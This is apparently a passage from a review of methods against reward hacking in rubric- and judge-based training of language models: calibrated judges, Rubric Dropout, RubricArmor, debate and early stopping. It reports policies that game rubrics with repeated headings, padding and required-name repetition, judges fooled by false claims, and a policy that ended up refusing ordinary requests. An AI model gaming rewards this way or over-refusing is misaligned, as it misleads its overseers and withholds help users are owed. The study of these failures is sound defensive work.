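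A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right are in fact right. An overconfident judge gives some wrong answers nearly full reward, so calibration should reduce the damage. (The soft labels in Constitutional AI similarly kept weak preferences from producing large differences in score.)

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a calibrated judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge has 26 billion parameters and gives a probability that an answer is correct without writing any text. The researchers asked it about each answer twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and averaged the two probabilities. They then adjusted the result p with

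log odds of reward = a × (log odds of p) + b

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, although the paper describes calibration as needing only about a hundred labels. The fitted values were a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a probability of 80% became a reward of about 0.71.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems. They varied only the reward and measured accuracy on 500 other problems with known answers.

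| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge based on the same model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

FuturixAI's judge did as well as the known answers without access to them. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to fool the judge. This result is much better than that of Wang's judges on school mathematics. The policy's improvement was measured against known answers, not by another model.

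The experiment doesn't show that calibration made the difference. The ordinary judge received the same calibration and differed only in how the researchers obtained its probabilities. The policy trained with that judge was 1.3 points less accurate, which could easily be chance with one run each (p = 0.16). Calibration changes how strongly training favours one answer over another, but because a is positive, it can't correct a judge that scores a wrong answer above a right one. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so its ability may explain much of the result.

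Calibration can also fail when the problems change. The researchers trained another policy only on problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong. On these problems, the judge's average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of answers were right. The policy reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% when trained using known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest calibrating again on about a hundred hard problems. That is easy in mathematics, but an essay has no correct answer to calibrate against. Developers could calibrate a judge to predict how often raters will prefer an essay, but the judge would then reproduce any flaws in the raters' preferences. The experiment included no subjective task.

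### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy trained on a fixed rubric can keep earning reward with the same trick. *Rubric Dropout* makes the trick less reliable by hiding a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

For example, suppose two responses each score 10 points above their group's average. The first gets all 10 points from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both keep an average advantage of 5 points. But the first response's advantage is always either 0 or 10, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. The extra noise in the first response's advantage should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The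 paper offers this only as an intuition.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to other questions, which had their own rubrics. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
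|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have produced a much better policy (67.5) than continuing to train with half the criteria hidden (57.4). With no criteria hidden, answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

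Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If each copy has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects. But hiding about 60% of the medical criteria made the late score slightly lower than hiding none.

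Small differences may be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They ran one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics with half the criteria hidden, and its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. Without dropout, the late score was 23.2.

Dropout is meant to make a flawed rubric harder to exploit, but the test mostly measured modelling error. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited nearly the same share of criteria with and without dropout. The stronger judge rejected fewer of those credits when the policy had trained with dropout, so the policy was earning less undeserved credit. Dropout can't add a missing criterion, such as a warning about honey and babies, and it keeps the bad ones. One training rubric, for a question about a childhood elbow injury, requires each of two names for the injury to appear at least twice.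 With dropout, the policy still earns credit for the repetition whenever that criterion isn't hidden.

### Repairing rubrics before training

RubricArmor looks for a rubric's gaps before the policy can find them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop in which language models attack and repair each rubric:

1. An attacker writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious flaw.
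2. A verifier checks that the response earns full marks, and a separate judge checks that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision. In one example, a response to a question about France's capital names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a check for the city's location.

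The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. On one group of tests, the repaired rubrics averaged 4.7 criteria, up from only 4.4, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

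They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. It raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method raised it to 22.8%. Qwen3-4B, which started at 40.0%, reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the best competitor.

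The paper gives scores only from the end of training, so it doesn't show whether repaired rubrics delay or prevent a decline. Yang and colleagues call their evidence about reward hacking indirect. They point out that the gains hold after adjusting for length and formatting, which models often inflate. But one of the tests was Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment GPT-4.1 accepted invented policies and requirements when judging the same test.

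The loop requires many language model calls for each prompt, but it runs only once, before training. It can also find only flaws that its judge can detect. If the judge doesn't identify honey as unsafe for babies, it won't confirm the attack, and the gap will remain in the rubric. If the judge wrongly confirms a flaw, the revised rubric may penalize good answers.

### Showing the judge what is wrong

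Checking a specific objection is usually quicker than searching a whole response for mistakes. In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. One of Anthropic's reward models preferred a fluent explanation that falsely claimed the Electoral College has 270 electors. An opponent could have replied that it has 538, which a rater can look up in a minute. Developers can also train a judge on debates about questions with known answers to teach it which objections to take seriously.

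Debate can expose flaws that a rubric doesn't mention, because the debaters can object to anything. But training rewards debaters for whatever convinces the judge, including false objections. Unless the judge can check the claims, debate has the same weakness as other rewards based on approval. A debate about whether a summary should be chatty or plain may end without any claim the judge can check.

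Criticism alone may not help much. When RubricArmor's attacker only described possible flaws, the rubrics picked the better response 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when it also wrote a response containing them. Nobody had confirmed that the described flaws were real, and RubricArmor suggests that repairs based on them penalized valid responses.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge's criticism without relying on anyone's opinion. They asked the judge to find the first wrong step in each of 800 failed solutions to math problems. The policy then tried to finish each solution from just before that step and from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time without the step and 6.9% with it, compared with 9.1% and 9.7% for steps chosen at random, so the judge was often identifying real mistakes. This test needs a known answer, as does having a judge commit to its own answer first. For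 a summary or an essay, the closest substitute is to ask raters to describe or correct the flaw, as Ziegler and colleagues suggested.

### Knowing when to stop

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty improved quality no more than stopping earlier did. Stopping early takes little extra compute, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop.

One way to detect overoptimization is to have a judge from another model family grade the policy at intervals. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers could afford to use it every 20 steps but not for every response. The policy's score from the stronger judge on medical questions peaked at about step 240, while its score from the training judge kept rising.

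If a held-out judge unfairly marks a response down, every training judge will appear to have overrated that response. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, because errors specific to one measure then cancel out on average. They recommend using measures that work differently, such as a program and a judge, rather than two similar language models.

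Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no other judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log probability without rubric − log probability with rubric)

where each log probability is an average per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy comes to write, without the rubric, what it would write with the rubric in front of it. For example, if the average log probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.6 and leaves the first unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1.

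In the four main training runs, this gap's correlation with the reward from the panel of three stronger judges ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak training judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking until the end. Any two curves that rise and then flatten will be highly correlated, so the timing of the peak is a better test. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

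An error of 100 steps can still matter when the peak comes early. The medical policy trained with the weak judge, for example, peaked at step 200 on HealthBench.

The gap also doesn't detect specification error, because it only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, not what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, so a developer relying on it would have kept training. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the starting policy's answers on 78% of prompts.

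People can catch such a decline by comparing whole answers without the rubric, but detecting a small one takes many comparisons. Suppose people prefer the earlier version 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result could easily be chance. About 400 comparisons reduce the margin to 5 points, just enough to detect the difference. Developers would have to repeat this at several checkpoints to find the peak.

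Human comparisons would be particularly useful for Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor, because language models scored the trained policies in both. The people comparing answers should not have supplied the training labels, and they need enough time to check facts. They should also read many answers from the same policy, because a habit of using stock phrases or mentioning goblins is easy to miss in a single reply. Liu and colleagues' policy had excellent scores from two model judges, and the researchers discovered only by reading its answers that it was refusing ordinary requests.
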